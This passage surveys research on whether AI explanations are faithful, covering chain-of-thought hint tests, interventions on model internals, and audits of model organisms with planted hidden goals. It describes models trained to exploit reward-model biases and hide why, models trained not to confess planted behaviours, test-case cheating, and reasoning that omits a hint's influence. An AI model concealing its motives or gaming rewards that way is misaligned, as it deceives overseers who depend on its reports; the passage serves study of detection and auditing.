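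Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, examined how far such rates depend on whoever, or whatever, looks for the acknowledgement. The study took 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights, from nine families, and gave them 498 questions with hints towards wrong answers. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times. Young classified the same 10,276 chains of thought in three ways:

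- A list of 38 search patterns looked for phrases such as "the professor suggested". It counted 74.4 per cent as faithful.
- A two-stage pipeline accepted every match from that list and sent the rest to three language models, which decided by majority vote. It counted 82.6 per cent.
- Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer, beyond a passing mention. It counted 69.7 per cent.

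The gaps were much larger for some hints than for others:

| What the hint exploits | Pipeline | Claude Sonnet 4 | Cohen's κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody's opinion | 97.3% | 53.9% | 0.06 |
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 68.6% | 35.5% | 0.11 |
| Data attached to the question | 60.4% | 69.9% | 0.36 |
| Improperly obtained information | 88.4% | 79.4% | 0.35 |
| The grading system | 80.6% | 77.7% | 0.42 |

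Cohen's κ corrects for agreement by luck. If two classifiers agree on a proportion *p*<sub>o</sub> of cases, and would agree on *p*<sub>e</sub> if their verdicts were unrelated, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

For hints based on an opinion, the classifiers agreed on 56.5 per cent of cases. They would have agreed on 53.7 per cent by chance, given how often each found an acknowledgement, so κ is only 0.06. In 883 of the 885 disagreements, only the pipeline found an acknowledgement, and in the other 2 only Sonnet did.

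The choice of classifier also changed which models ranked highest. Qwen3.5-27B came first under the pipeline, with 98.9 per cent, but seventh under Sonnet, with 68.3 per cent. OLMo-3.1-32B was ninth under the pipeline and third under Sonnet. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.67, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.90. Those two models account for about three quarters of the summed squared differences in rank, and Seed-1.6-Flash was last under both classifiers, so the rankings agree more closely than those two shifts suggest.

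A typical disputed text says roughly that the professor suggested B and that careful analysis of the chemistry also leads to B. The search patterns classify this as faithful because it mentions the professor. Sonnet classifies it as unfaithful because the text presents the analysis as the reason. Young considers both classifications defensible, and they may be as ways of detecting a mention. But the experiment kept this text because the model had changed its answer to B after receiving the hint. If the hint caused the change, a claim to have reached B independently is false, and Sonnet's stricter classification is better. That classification still comes from only one model, and Young had no human labels to check it against.

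The result also depends on which text is searched. In *Lie to Me*, a keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5 per cent of the models' thinking text but in only 28.6 per cent of their final answers.

### Three readings of disagreement

Young takes these results as evidence that faithfulness is not an objective property of a model. The measures might instead disagree because they capture several legitimate concepts, or because they capture one concept badly.

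The case for several concepts is good when the conflict disappears once each claim is spelled out. It is true both that "dull" was enough and that "not" was needed. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) similarly defend chains of thought that fail the hint test. With three small models, the test labelled at least 80 per cent of chains of thought unfaithful. They then replaced each of those texts with three dots. For one model and one kind of hint, the answer changed in 60 per cent of cases, so in those cases the text had affected the answer even though it never mentioned the hint. They argue that many such texts are incomplete, which is a lesser fault than being false.

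They also sampled many chains of thought for each question. One model had a nearly 90 per cent chance of mentioning a professor's hint at least once in 16 attempts, but extra attempts hardly raised the chance that it would mention hints hidden in metadata. Omitting something is different from stating a falsehood, but neither result shows that what the chains of thought did say was true. An invented argument about chemistry can also lead a model to its answer. A user who reads only one chain of thought isn't helped by an honest one that the model might have written instead.

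Noise in faithfulness measures is hard to spot because it can look like a difference in what they measure. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) reports that two measures gave opposite verdicts on about 48 per cent of cases in one dataset, close to the 50 per cent expected from a pair of coin tosses. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) reports correlations of roughly 0.10 to 0.30 between a new measure and existing ones, and calls them expected because the measures test different things. That may be right, but a measure that was mostly noise would also correlate weakly with the others. If two measures each correlate at only 0.5 with a repeat of themselves, their correlation with each other should not exceed about 0.5, even if they measure the same property. Repeating each measure would help to show whether the low agreement comes from noise or from a difference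 in what they measure.

The claim that faithfulness is not a single property is more plausible for models than for individual explanations. In any one case, the hint either changed the answer or didn't, and the explanation either admits this or doesn't, although some explanations are vague. A model's overall faithfulness rate, however, is an average over the hints the experimenter chose. Even with Sonnet as the only judge, the rate across all 12 models ranged from 35.5 to 79.4 per cent depending on the hint, so a different mix of hints would have given a different overall rate for the same models.

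Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, went beyond correlations by training models to score well on one measure and checking how their scores on the others changed. They left out the hint test because its results are sensitive to the classifier. Four of their measures alter the chain of thought, for instance by inserting a mistake or paraphrasing part of it. Training on one of these four improved another in 96 of 144 comparisons, where 72 would be expected if gains and losses were equally likely. But after training on inserted mistakes, the paraphrasing score fell in 8 of 12 cases. This may be because a model scores well on paraphrasing if its answer stays the same, but on the other three if its answer changes.

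That pattern suggests that the four measures partly overlap, but what they share may not be faithfulness. Sun and colleagues found that when several measures improved together, it was mostly because the reasoning matched the final answer better. Reasoning can consistently support an answer even when the model chose that answer for another reason.

### When agreement is evidence

Suppose a highlight is as likely to be faithful as not, and three tests each give the right verdict 80 per cent of the time. If the highlight passes all three and their errors are independent, the probability that it is faithful is

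$$\frac{0.8^3}{0.8^3 + 0.2^3} \approx 0.985.$$

If the tests all go wrong on the same cases, the second and third add no evidence, and the probability stays at 0.8. For the same reason, psychologists checking for convergent validity compare measures that use different methods.

Much of the reported agreement is between measures that are nearly the same. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) reports correlations of at least 0.67 between three scores and concludes that they agree. All three use the same interventions, and the two that agree best record the same change in probability, one directly and the other as a logarithm. Their agreement shows that the result doesn't depend on the choice of scale, but it can't show that the interventions reveal faithfulness.

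Sufficiency and comprehensiveness also assume that a model treats a text with missing words much as it treats an ordinary one. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) deliberately violated this assumption by wrapping a classifier in a program that recognizes cut-up texts and returns whatever probability gives the best score, while leaving whole texts to the original classifier. Both measures improved, although the predictions and highlights for ordinary texts stayed the same. On film reviews, the comprehensiveness score of even randomly chosen highlights rose from 0.01 to 0.65, while the best real method scored 0.38 without the wrapper. Hsia and colleagues also devised ways to encode a label in the choice of highlighted words that get top scores from EVAL-X, an evaluator designed to detect such encoding.

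A more demanding check uses explanations that researchers have designed to differ in faithfulness. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) edits models to produce pairs of explanations, one faithful and one unfaithful, and counts how often a measure scores the faithful one higher. Random guessing would get half of the pairs right, and agreement with other measures doesn't count toward the score. This check assumes that the edit changed what the model relies on in the intended way, but researchers can test that separately by examining the edited model's behavior.

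## Tests that predict behaviour or intervene on the model

A true explanation should have checkable consequences. Some researchers test whether a model's explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers to new questions. Others change the model's internal state and see whether its output changes as the explanation implies. An explanation can pass either test for the wrong reason, so a pass is weak evidence without a control.

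### Predicting answers to altered questions

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested the explanations of 18 language models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. They turned records from seven datasets into questions with two possible answers, such as whether a patient has heart disease. Each model answered a question and explained its answer. Five other language models then predicted, with and without the explanation, how it would answer a second question based on a real record that differed from the first in at most two details.

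If *A*<sub>0</sub> is the predictors' accuracy without the explanation and *A*<sub>1</sub> their accuracy with it, the normalized simulatability gain is

$$\mathrm{NSG} = \frac{A_1 - A_0}{1 - A_0}.$$

If accuracy rises from 70 to 79 per cent, the explanations have removed 9 of the 30 points of error, a gain of 30 per cent. Over 7,000 pairs of questions, every model's explanations helped, with gains of 11 to 37 per cent. The average gain was 43 per cent for questions about diabetes but only 6 per cent for moral dilemmas.

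Between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations, depending on the model, were "highly misleading", meaning that all five predictors wrongly predicted the model's second answer after reading them. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, and explained that since the numbers were equal it would follow "the principle of not taking active measures". When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve. The principle would have given the same answer both times, so it can't be the whole reason for its first choice.

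Each model answered each question only once, and a model that answers partly at random will sometimes contradict a good explanation. Mayne and colleagues measured this effect in two models by repeating the questions. Randomness alone would have limited the gain to 78 per cent for one model and 91 per cent for the other, but the actual gains were about 35 per cent for both, so most of the shortfall has another cause.

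### Why a useful explanation may not be about the model

To find out where the gain comes from, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer. These substitutes produced gains of 28 to 33 per cent, compared with 30 to 36 per cent for the models' own explanations, so explanations of another model's answer provided about nine tenths of the benefit. Such an explanation can help because different models weigh factors such as symptoms or salaries in similar ways, or because it reminds the predictor what usually matters in such cases.

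Mayne and colleagues attribute the remaining two to four percentage points to self-knowledge, which is plausible because the advantage appeared in all five model families they compared. They also conclude that the explanations contain information nobody could derive from a model's inputs and outputs. The experiment doesn't establish that, because they did not try to write explanations from a long record of each model's answers.

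An explanation can also predict well because the factor it names is correlated with the real one. Suppose a lender's network rejects people because of their postcode, but the explanation cites low income. Among real applicants, those with higher incomes often live in other postcodes and are often approved, so an observer who believed the explanation would make good predictions. To expose the error, the test needs applicants with different incomes but the same postcode. Real records keep the questions realistic but also preserve correlations like this one.

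### Training a model to explain itself

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) scored explanations against measurements of the model being explained. In one task, they ran the model Qwen3-8B on a phrase such as "Paris is the capital of" and replaced some of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of". An explainer model had to state whether the output would change, and to what. In another task, the input was a multiple-choice question with a hint such as "Hint: B", and the explainer had to state what would happen to the answer if the hint were removed.

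The researchers trained two explainers on examples of these experiments and tested them on new ones. The table gives the percentage of explanations that were completely correct.

| Explainer | Replaced activations | Removed hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |

Before training, Qwen predicted that the hint made a difference in only 8.6 per cent of cases, when the hint actually made a difference in about half. Training largely corrected this underestimate, and Qwen learned to explain itself better than Llama learned to explain Qwen.

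I think the test is still independent, within limits, even though the training used the same kind of experiment. The explainer had not trained on the test questions, and Qwen's actual response to each of them could have contradicted the explanation. The scores are therefore good evidence about further questions of the same kind, but much weaker evidence about other influences. A model that has learned to report the effect of "Hint: B" might still not report that a user's opinion swayed it, and checking this would require measuring the effect of opinions.

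Training an explainer on measurements also passes on any faults in them. In Li and colleagues' third task, the explainer described what activates a feature, and the "correct" answers were labels from an existing automated method. The trained explainer's descriptions predicted the features' activity slightly better than the labels did. Scoring the explainer on how well it matched the labels would have marked down accurate descriptions wherever the labels were wrong.

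The explainer is a modified copy of Qwen, and Li and colleagues tested its explanations of the original model, not of itself. This is a further complication for developers who want a deployed model to explain itself. Li and colleagues also state that such explanations must always be validated by more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

### From Texas to California

Interventions can test the steps between input and output, which predictions of behaviour do not test. For example, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes an Anthropic experiment on how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas. The researchers first built a more readable approximation of the model out of 30 million features and traced which of these led to "Austin". They hypothesised that, in the real model, "Dallas" activates "Texas", which combines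 with "capital" to produce "Austin". They named and grouped the features before measuring the effects of any intervention, so they could not adjust the labels to fit the results.

The researchers then suppressed one group of features at a time in the real model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected those for naming a capital, and the model output the capitals of other states. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made the model output something other than a capital. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model output "Sacramento".

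The answer "Sacramento" is much stronger evidence than the loss of "Austin" alone would have been, because almost any serious damage to the network could stop it from giving the right answer, but very little would make it give the capital of California. Suppressing the capital features had earlier changed the kind of answer the model gave, which counts against the possibility that the California features promoted "Sacramento" by simple association, without any step for finding a capital.

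The experiment does not show how much the model normally relies on this route. Lindsey and colleagues also found a shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin" that operates alongside it. They suppressed features by setting them to negative multiples of their usual values, which may put the model in a state it never enters in ordinary use.

Some of the checks could not have failed, because part of the method held early layers at chosen values, which guaranteed that certain features would respond as predicted. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's final output, which the method did not guarantee. They also report that their approach gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the Dallas example is favourable.

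### From a rabbit to a mouse

An experimenter can also intervene by editing a description from a natural language autoencoder (NLA), whose reconstructor turns a change in the words into a change in the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which the model normally follows with a line ending in "rabbit". The NLA's description of the activation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and rebuilt an activation from each version. If Δ is the difference between the two, the intervention changes the original activation *h* to

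$$h + \alpha\,\lVert h \rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert},$$

where α sets the strength.

With α at 0.5 or more, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The intervention failed about half the time and produced some odd lines, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked consistently on Claude 3.5 Haiku at a layer where earlier research had located the planning. The NLA for Opus may therefore have been applied to the wrong layer.

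The result shows that the NLA can turn words into a vector that affects the model's choice of rhyme. It is weaker evidence that the original description was true. As Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge, the vector may simply have made "mouse" more likely because the edited text contained that word. This could have happened even if the model had never planned to write "rabbit". Applying the same vector elsewhere in the poem would be a useful control. Lindsey and colleagues did something similar with this poem in Claude 3.5 Haiku, using features instead of an NLA. Their intervention changed the rhyme only when applied at the end of the first line, which is better evidence that the model was planning there.

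In another experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an edit that did not contain the desired answer. A user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model nearly always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description of the formula. The model then gave odd numbers more often, and the edit had a larger effect than a random vector.

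This is stronger evidence that the description captured something the model was using. But a random vector is a weak control because it has no meaning. Any mention of a penalty might make the model more obedient, in which case a vector about a penalty for something unrelated to numbers would also work. The model's behaviour was also fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it with the public version of Opus.

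### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

Researchers can apply an explanation method to a network with random weights to test whether it produces convincing explanations even when the network has learned nothing. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) did this for methods that highlight the parts of an image that mattered to a classifier. They randomized a trained network's weights layer by layer, starting from the output, and compared the new highlights with the old. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels, which left no real connection between image and label to learn.

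Two of the methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, gave nearly the same highlights after the weights had become random. Their highlights resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without using the network. Such highlights look convincing because a person would expect a bird classifier to use the edges of the bird. Two other methods, plain gradients and GradCAM, passed the test.

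*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that this verdict depends on the images used. When each image contained two objects and only one determined the label, Guided Backpropagation passed too. A method may look insensitive to the network when the image has only one object to highlight.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) extends the idea to other kinds of explanation. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance. The proposed remedy for AI is to run the whole analysis on *B* randomized networks as well. If *k* of them score at least as high as the real one, the p-value is

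$$p = \frac{k+1}{B+1}.$$

When 7 of 100 randomized networks match or beat the real one, *p* is 8/101, or about 0.08, which is not significant at the usual 0.05 threshold.

One experiment applied this test to BERT, an older language model, by training simple classifiers to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using BERT's activations. The classifiers beat guessing at every layer, but never did significantly better than classifiers trained on randomized copies of BERT. For parts of speech, classifiers did significantly better than this control only at the middle layers. The layers that failed the test may still contain the relevant information. A random network passes on much of what is in the words it receives, and a classifier can pick that up, so its success at those layers is not evidence of anything BERT learned.

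Some results survive demanding controls. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* compares the features that are active when a model answers directly with those active when it answers after writing out its reasoning. Removing the features common to both made the direct answer much less likely, while removing the same number of other active features had almost no effect, even when the researchers matched the overall size of the change. The direct answer therefore depends on features that are also active after the reasoning. But the features that mattered did not always appear in the written reasoning, so the result doesn't show that the text is a true account.

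### A control with scrambled labels

When a language model explains an answer it has already given, it runs a new computation. That computation might use whatever caused the answer or might construct a plausible story from the answer alone. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) planted a cause to try to find out which.

The cue was a sentence placed before a multiple-choice question: "A domain expert reviewing this question concluded that the answer is (X)." X was always wrong. Across 2,116 questions, the cue raised the rate at which three models chose X by 64 to 68 percentage points, but their explanations mentioned the expert in only 0.4 to 6.4 per cent of cases. A model can use a cue that its explanation doesn't mention, so Eftekharizadeh looked at the activations. In every comparison, the prompts all stated that the model had chosen X and differed only in which option the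 expert favoured.

Two common kinds of evidence failed early. A few components seemed to carry 2.4 times as much of the cue's effect as comparable components chosen at random, but the ratio fell to 1.85 on other questions, below the required 2.0. Copying activations from the answering computation into the explaining one changed the output by 0.194. Copying them from a run in which the expert had named a different option changed it by 0.189, so nearly all of the effect came from the copying itself rather than from what the expert had said.

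The main test was a search for a direction in the activations that represents the cue. For each question, Eftekharizadeh recorded the activation with each of two cues and subtracted one from the other, which cancels whatever is specific to the question. These differences gave an estimated vector for each option letter, and the direction from one option to another is the difference between their vectors. The estimates explained 94 to 97 per cent of the variation (*R*²) on questions not used to make them.

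To test whether the model uses a direction *v* of length 1, one can remove it from the activation:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v.$$

If *h* is (3, 2) and *v* is (1, 0), the result is (0, 2). Eftekharizadeh measured the effect on the probabilities of the explanation's first word, on a scale where 1 is the effect of actually changing the cue.

The largest effect was in Llama-3.2-3B, where *R*² was 0.95. This effect was only 0.28 per cent of the effect of changing the cue, but it was reliably above zero. In all three repetitions, it was also larger than the effect of random directions with the same statistical spread as the activations. Many researchers would have stopped testing at this point and reported that the explanation uses the cue.

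Eftekharizadeh added a stricter control by scrambling the option labels and fitting a new direction with the same procedure. This direction should no longer represent the difference between the two options, yet removing it reproduced 61 to 76 per cent of the effect of removing the original direction. The control required this share to be reliably below half, so the result failed. The two removals changed the activation by similar amounts, so a larger edit does not explain the scrambled direction's effect.

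The control may be stricter than intended. The scrambled direction is still a weighted combination of differences between activations with different cues, so it may retain some information about the options. If it does, part of the effect it reproduces could come from the cue. Even so, a high *R*² and outperforming random directions were clearly not enough to show that the model used this particular direction.

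Of the other two models, Qwen3-1.7B showed no effect and Qwen3-8B showed an effect of about 0.01 per cent. A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, passed a version of the test that replaced the cue's value instead of removing it. The effect was 0.00047 and exceeded both controls every time. But the cue edit was about three times as large as the scrambled control's edit and twelve times as large as the random control's. Edits can differ in size even when every direction has a length of 1. For example, removing the (1, 0) direction from (3, 2) changes it by 3, while removing (0, 1) changes it by only 2. Eftekharizadeh reported that the model passed under the original rule but did not accept the result as clean evidence that it uses the cue.

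Eftekharizadeh also had a rule for where to intervene, which was to use the layer where the cue was easiest to recover on separate questions, regardless of whether the intervention worked there. A researcher who tries every layer and reports the best one is likely to find an effect somewhere, as with the selection of circuit components. For the same reason, Eftekharizadeh analysed the final test questions only once. In Llama-3.2-1B, removing the direction had a positive effect on an earlier set of questions but not on the final set.

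The rule could miss the layer where the cue acts. The cue was easiest to recover at layer 2 or 3, close to where its words enter the networks, but the explanation might use it at a different layer. Choosing the layer by the test's outcome would be more likely to find the right one, and could be acceptable if the researcher then ran the test and its controls at the chosen layer on fresh questions.

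For this reason, Eftekharizadeh reads a failure only as "not established", not as proof that the explanation ignores the cue. Even a clean pass would have been ambiguous, because changing the expert's choice from X to another option also turns agreement with the model's answer into disagreement, and the model might respond to the disagreement rather than the option.

### Whether every test rests on a definition

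All of these tests depend on disputable choices. Mayne and colleagues decided which questions count as similar, and Eftekharizadeh decided that a control may reproduce up to half of an effect. A critic could therefore argue that testing does not escape the problem with definitions. Calling an explanation faithful because it passes a test is also an operational definition, and checking whether the test is valid requires another test, which needs its own definition.

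The objection is right that every test result needs interpretation. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* points out that researchers generally don't know which parts of an image should be highlighted, so they have no correct answer against which to verify the sanity checks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* concedes that researchers can choose a task that favours their preferred explanation, and asks only that they disclose the choice.

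Researchers can define what counts as success without determining the result. Lindsey and colleagues decided that "Sacramento" would support their hypothesis, but the model could still have answered "Austin". By contrast, notices produced by the Wells Fargo rule meet their criterion no matter how the network works.

A test is informative to the extent that true explanations pass it more often than false ones. A coin toss is uninformative, even though an explanation can fail it, because true and false explanations pass equally often. Suppose an explanation is as likely to be true as false, and a test passes 90 per cent of true explanations. If it also passes 80 per cent of false ones, a pass raises the probability that the explanation is true from 50 to only 53 per cent. If it passes 10 per cent of false ones, a pass raises that probability to 90 per cent.

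Controls help to estimate how often false explanations pass a test, which is a question of fact even though people chose the test. The estimate relies on its own assumptions, as Regnault's thermometers did, but a further test can rely on different ones. Finding suitable false explanations is harder. To test a claim about a model's hidden goal, researchers need some models known to have the goal and others known to lack it.

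## Audits of models with a planted hidden goal

Researchers train a hidden goal into a model, which they call a model organism, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study in place of people. An auditor who doesn't know the goal then tries to find it. Because the researchers planted the goal, they can check the auditor's answer, which nobody can do for an ordinary model.

Even the people who build an organism don't know everything about it. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues trained 56 organisms for *AuditBench* (2026), then discovered that some had an unintended habit of writing the user's next message after their own answer. The cause was a bug that had put user messages in place of the model's answers in about 11 per cent of one set of training examples. The team corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments. Before that, an auditor who reported the habit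 would have been right, but anyone checking the report against the planted behaviour would have marked it wrong. Researchers who plant a goal therefore know that one statement about the model is true, but they don't know which other statements are false.

### The auditing game

The best-known model with a planted hidden goal is a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku built by Marks and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic. Its goal concerns reward models, which score a language model's answers during training so that it learns to give high-scoring answers. Reward models make mistakes, and a language model can learn to exploit those mistakes.

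In the first of two training stages, the model learned from documents about an invented Oxford study. The study's supposed finding was that all reward models share 52 biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. In the second stage, the researchers trained the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal why. The model also exploited biases left out of the second stage, which suggests that it had learned a general aim and not just 47 habits. The invented research also gave the model a motive for secrecy, because in the version that Sheshadri and colleagues reprint, reward models give very low scores to answers that blame a model's behaviour on flaws in its training.

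Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its goal or how it had been trained. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the goal, using sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to make the model reveal it, and searches of the data. The fourth team could only converse with the model, and failed. One failure is weak evidence about the value of access, since that team may also have been less skilled or less lucky. The successes also do not show how much the interpretability tools found in the activations. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that these tools worked by helping auditors trace the odd behaviour back to the training data.

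People who have learned the hidden goal can't repeat the audit, so Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced the human teams with AI agents in *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that these agents could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the audited model, but failed with one trained on text that left out the invented study. The autoencoder may have served mainly as an elaborate way to search for documents that revealed the goal.

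### Finding the goal without the training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested a natural language autoencoder (NLA), trained on generic text, on the same model organism. Their auditor was an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it did not know about the published game. To win, the agent had to establish that the model's odd habits exploited what the model had learned were known biases of reward models.

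Anthropic reports that agents without access to the organism's training data won between 12 and 15 per cent of the time with the NLA and less than 3 per cent without it, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, applied the NLA throughout the answer, and found the addition described as an instance of known reward-model biases.

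For this organism, the NLA also helped agents who could search all the training data. But agents who could search only the first-stage data did better still, even without the NLA, which gave them no benefit. They often searched for "reward model" and found the invented study almost immediately, whereas agents with all the data looked mainly in the second stage because they expected the cause of bad behaviour to be there.

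A success rate of 13 per cent is more useful than it looks if the audit is easy to repeat. Ten independent runs would include at least one success about 75 per cent of the time, since 1 − 0.87<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.75. But the auditor would have ten reports, most of them wrong, and would need some other way to tell which to believe.

### Asking questions about an activation

An NLA writes whatever its training has led it to write about an activation. An activation oracle is a language model that answers a particular question about one, such as "What is the secret word?" Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, put placeholder symbols in the oracle's prompt and add the activation to the oracle's own internal state at those positions. If **h** is that state after the oracle's second layer and **v** is the activation, the new state is

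$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \lVert \mathbf{h} \rVert \frac{\mathbf{v}}{\lVert \mathbf{v} \rVert}.$$

The fraction rescales **v** to the same length as **h**, so activations of any size have a comparable effect. The oracle learns from about a million examples. Some are questions about instructions given to the model, some are yes-or-no questions about a text, and in others the oracle must predict the words before or after the activation.

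Karvonen and colleagues tested oracles on models with planted secrets. One set of 20 models gives hints about a secret word but never says it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier interpretability method. On models that follow coded instructions without revealing them, the oracle scored 59 per cent and the earlier method 52 per cent, but a method that used only prompts did better than either. The oracles had trained only on activations from the original models, before the secrets were planted. The input text never contained the secret word, so the oracle couldn't have found it by repeating the prompt.

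### Fifty-six organisms

AuditBench tests auditing tools on a wider range of planted behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues chose 14, including flattery, a hidden preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and scepticism about AI regulation that appears only when a user mentions specific legislation. For each behaviour, they trained some models on conversations that demonstrate it and others on 40,000 invented documents that describe it. They report that the document-trained models admitted the behaviour on about 51 per cent of test prompts and the conversation-trained models on about 9 per cent.

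The team therefore trained every model not to confess, using one of two methods. In the milder method, the model imitated transcripts from which another model had removed the confessions. The stricter method also penalized the original confessions. Combining 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and these two ways of concealing them produced 56 models.

An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess matched the planted behaviour.

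| What the agent had besides ordinary conversation | Runs that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Batches of raw text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Batches of prompts that make the model write the user's message | 53.2% |
| Batches of prompts that force the first words of the model's answer | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques, with the agent writing each prompt itself | 34.5–35.0% |
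| Results from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Answers after "honesty" steering | 22.3% |

The three best tools use only text. A second language model writes up to 100 varied prompts at a time, and the agent receives all the results. Tools that use the model's activations, such as activation oracles and sparse autoencoders, helped mainly with document-trained models that had received the milder concealment training, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On models with the stricter training, they lowered it by 3 to 4 points.

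### When good evidence does not help

Sheshadri and colleagues also scored each tool without an agent, by having a language model judge whether the tool's output pointed to the planted behaviour. Some tools did well on this test but didn't help the agent, which the team calls the tool-to-agent gap.

One reason is that the agents often ignored their tools. They never used text continuation in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Another reason is that tools could distract them. Agents that could read Petri's results found a habit of deferring to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without Petri. But they found a concealed concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, compared with 60 without Petri. Agents that read the results questioned the model about a third as often as agents without Petri, and in half of those runs they used their questions to test ideas taken from Petri.

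The agents also misinterpreted good evidence. One model cheats on programming problems by writing code that handles only the test cases. The sparse autoencoder's output included features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The output was relevant and may have been perfectly accurate, but it didn't give the agents a hypothesis they could test.

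A high score for a tool tested alone is therefore weak evidence that the tool will improve an audit. How much it helps also depends on who uses it, and a more capable agent might have known how to use the programming features.

### A good lead may still be a false statement

Finding a planted goal shows that a tool can supply useful leads, but not that each statement it makes is faithful. AuditBench counts a run of ten guesses as a success if at least one is correct, and 58 per cent of runs with the best tool succeed. If each successful run contained exactly one correct guess, 100 runs would yield 58 correct guesses out of 1,000, or 5.8 per cent. A few of the others might describe real habits that nobody planted, but the success rate would be the same if they were all false.

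Honesty steering is meant to make a model's answers more honest by adding a vector to its activations. Sheshadri and colleagues found that steered models often confessed to misalignment they did not have. An auditor who took these confessions as faithful reports would have accused the model of the wrong things.

The source of an NLA's correct answer can also be unclear. The verbalizer that named reward-model biases began as a copy of the organism, so it had already learned about the invented study. A description that mentions the study could therefore come from the activation or from the verbalizer's own weights. Either source could lead the auditor to the goal, but the description would be faithful only if it came from the activation. There is some evidence that the activation contributed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also trained NLAs at a later layer, and these often mentioned individual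 biases but did not mention reward models. A more direct control would give the successful verbalizer activations from a model that had never learned about the study.

Activation oracles raise the same problem. Anthropic gives the example of a model that represents several clues about a user but not the conclusion that the user is Irish. An oracle might combine the clues itself and report that the model represents the user as Irish. That report would be false even if the user is Irish.

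Asking an oracle the same question several times helps to separate good leads from bad ones. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) asked an oracle for the secret word ten times per item and kept an answer only if at least eight attempts agreed. This raised accuracy from 46.6 to 94.3 per cent, but only 19.4 per cent of items passed the filter. The researchers could measure accuracy because they had chosen the secret word. On other questions, agreement may mean only that the oracle gives a default answer. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) asked an oracle what number a model was about to produce, and it answered "the number 10" for sums whose answers ranged from −8,369 to 2,408.

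### The argument from usefulness

Google DeepMind's interpretability team argued in late 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, that success on such tasks is the right standard anyway. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, and had measured progress by how accurately the autoencoders rebuilt activations from a few features. Looking back, the researchers could not say what a lower reconstruction error meant or how low it had to be. They learned more from tasks with a clear result. For instance, they had predicted that classifiers built on sparse autoencoders would handle unfamiliar data better, and found this mostly false.

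They now recommend choosing a measurable task that stands in for the real aim, trying the simplest methods first, and developing complicated ones only if those fail. They count the game by Marks and colleagues as a good task of this kind, because an auditor must work out what is going on inside a model to win.

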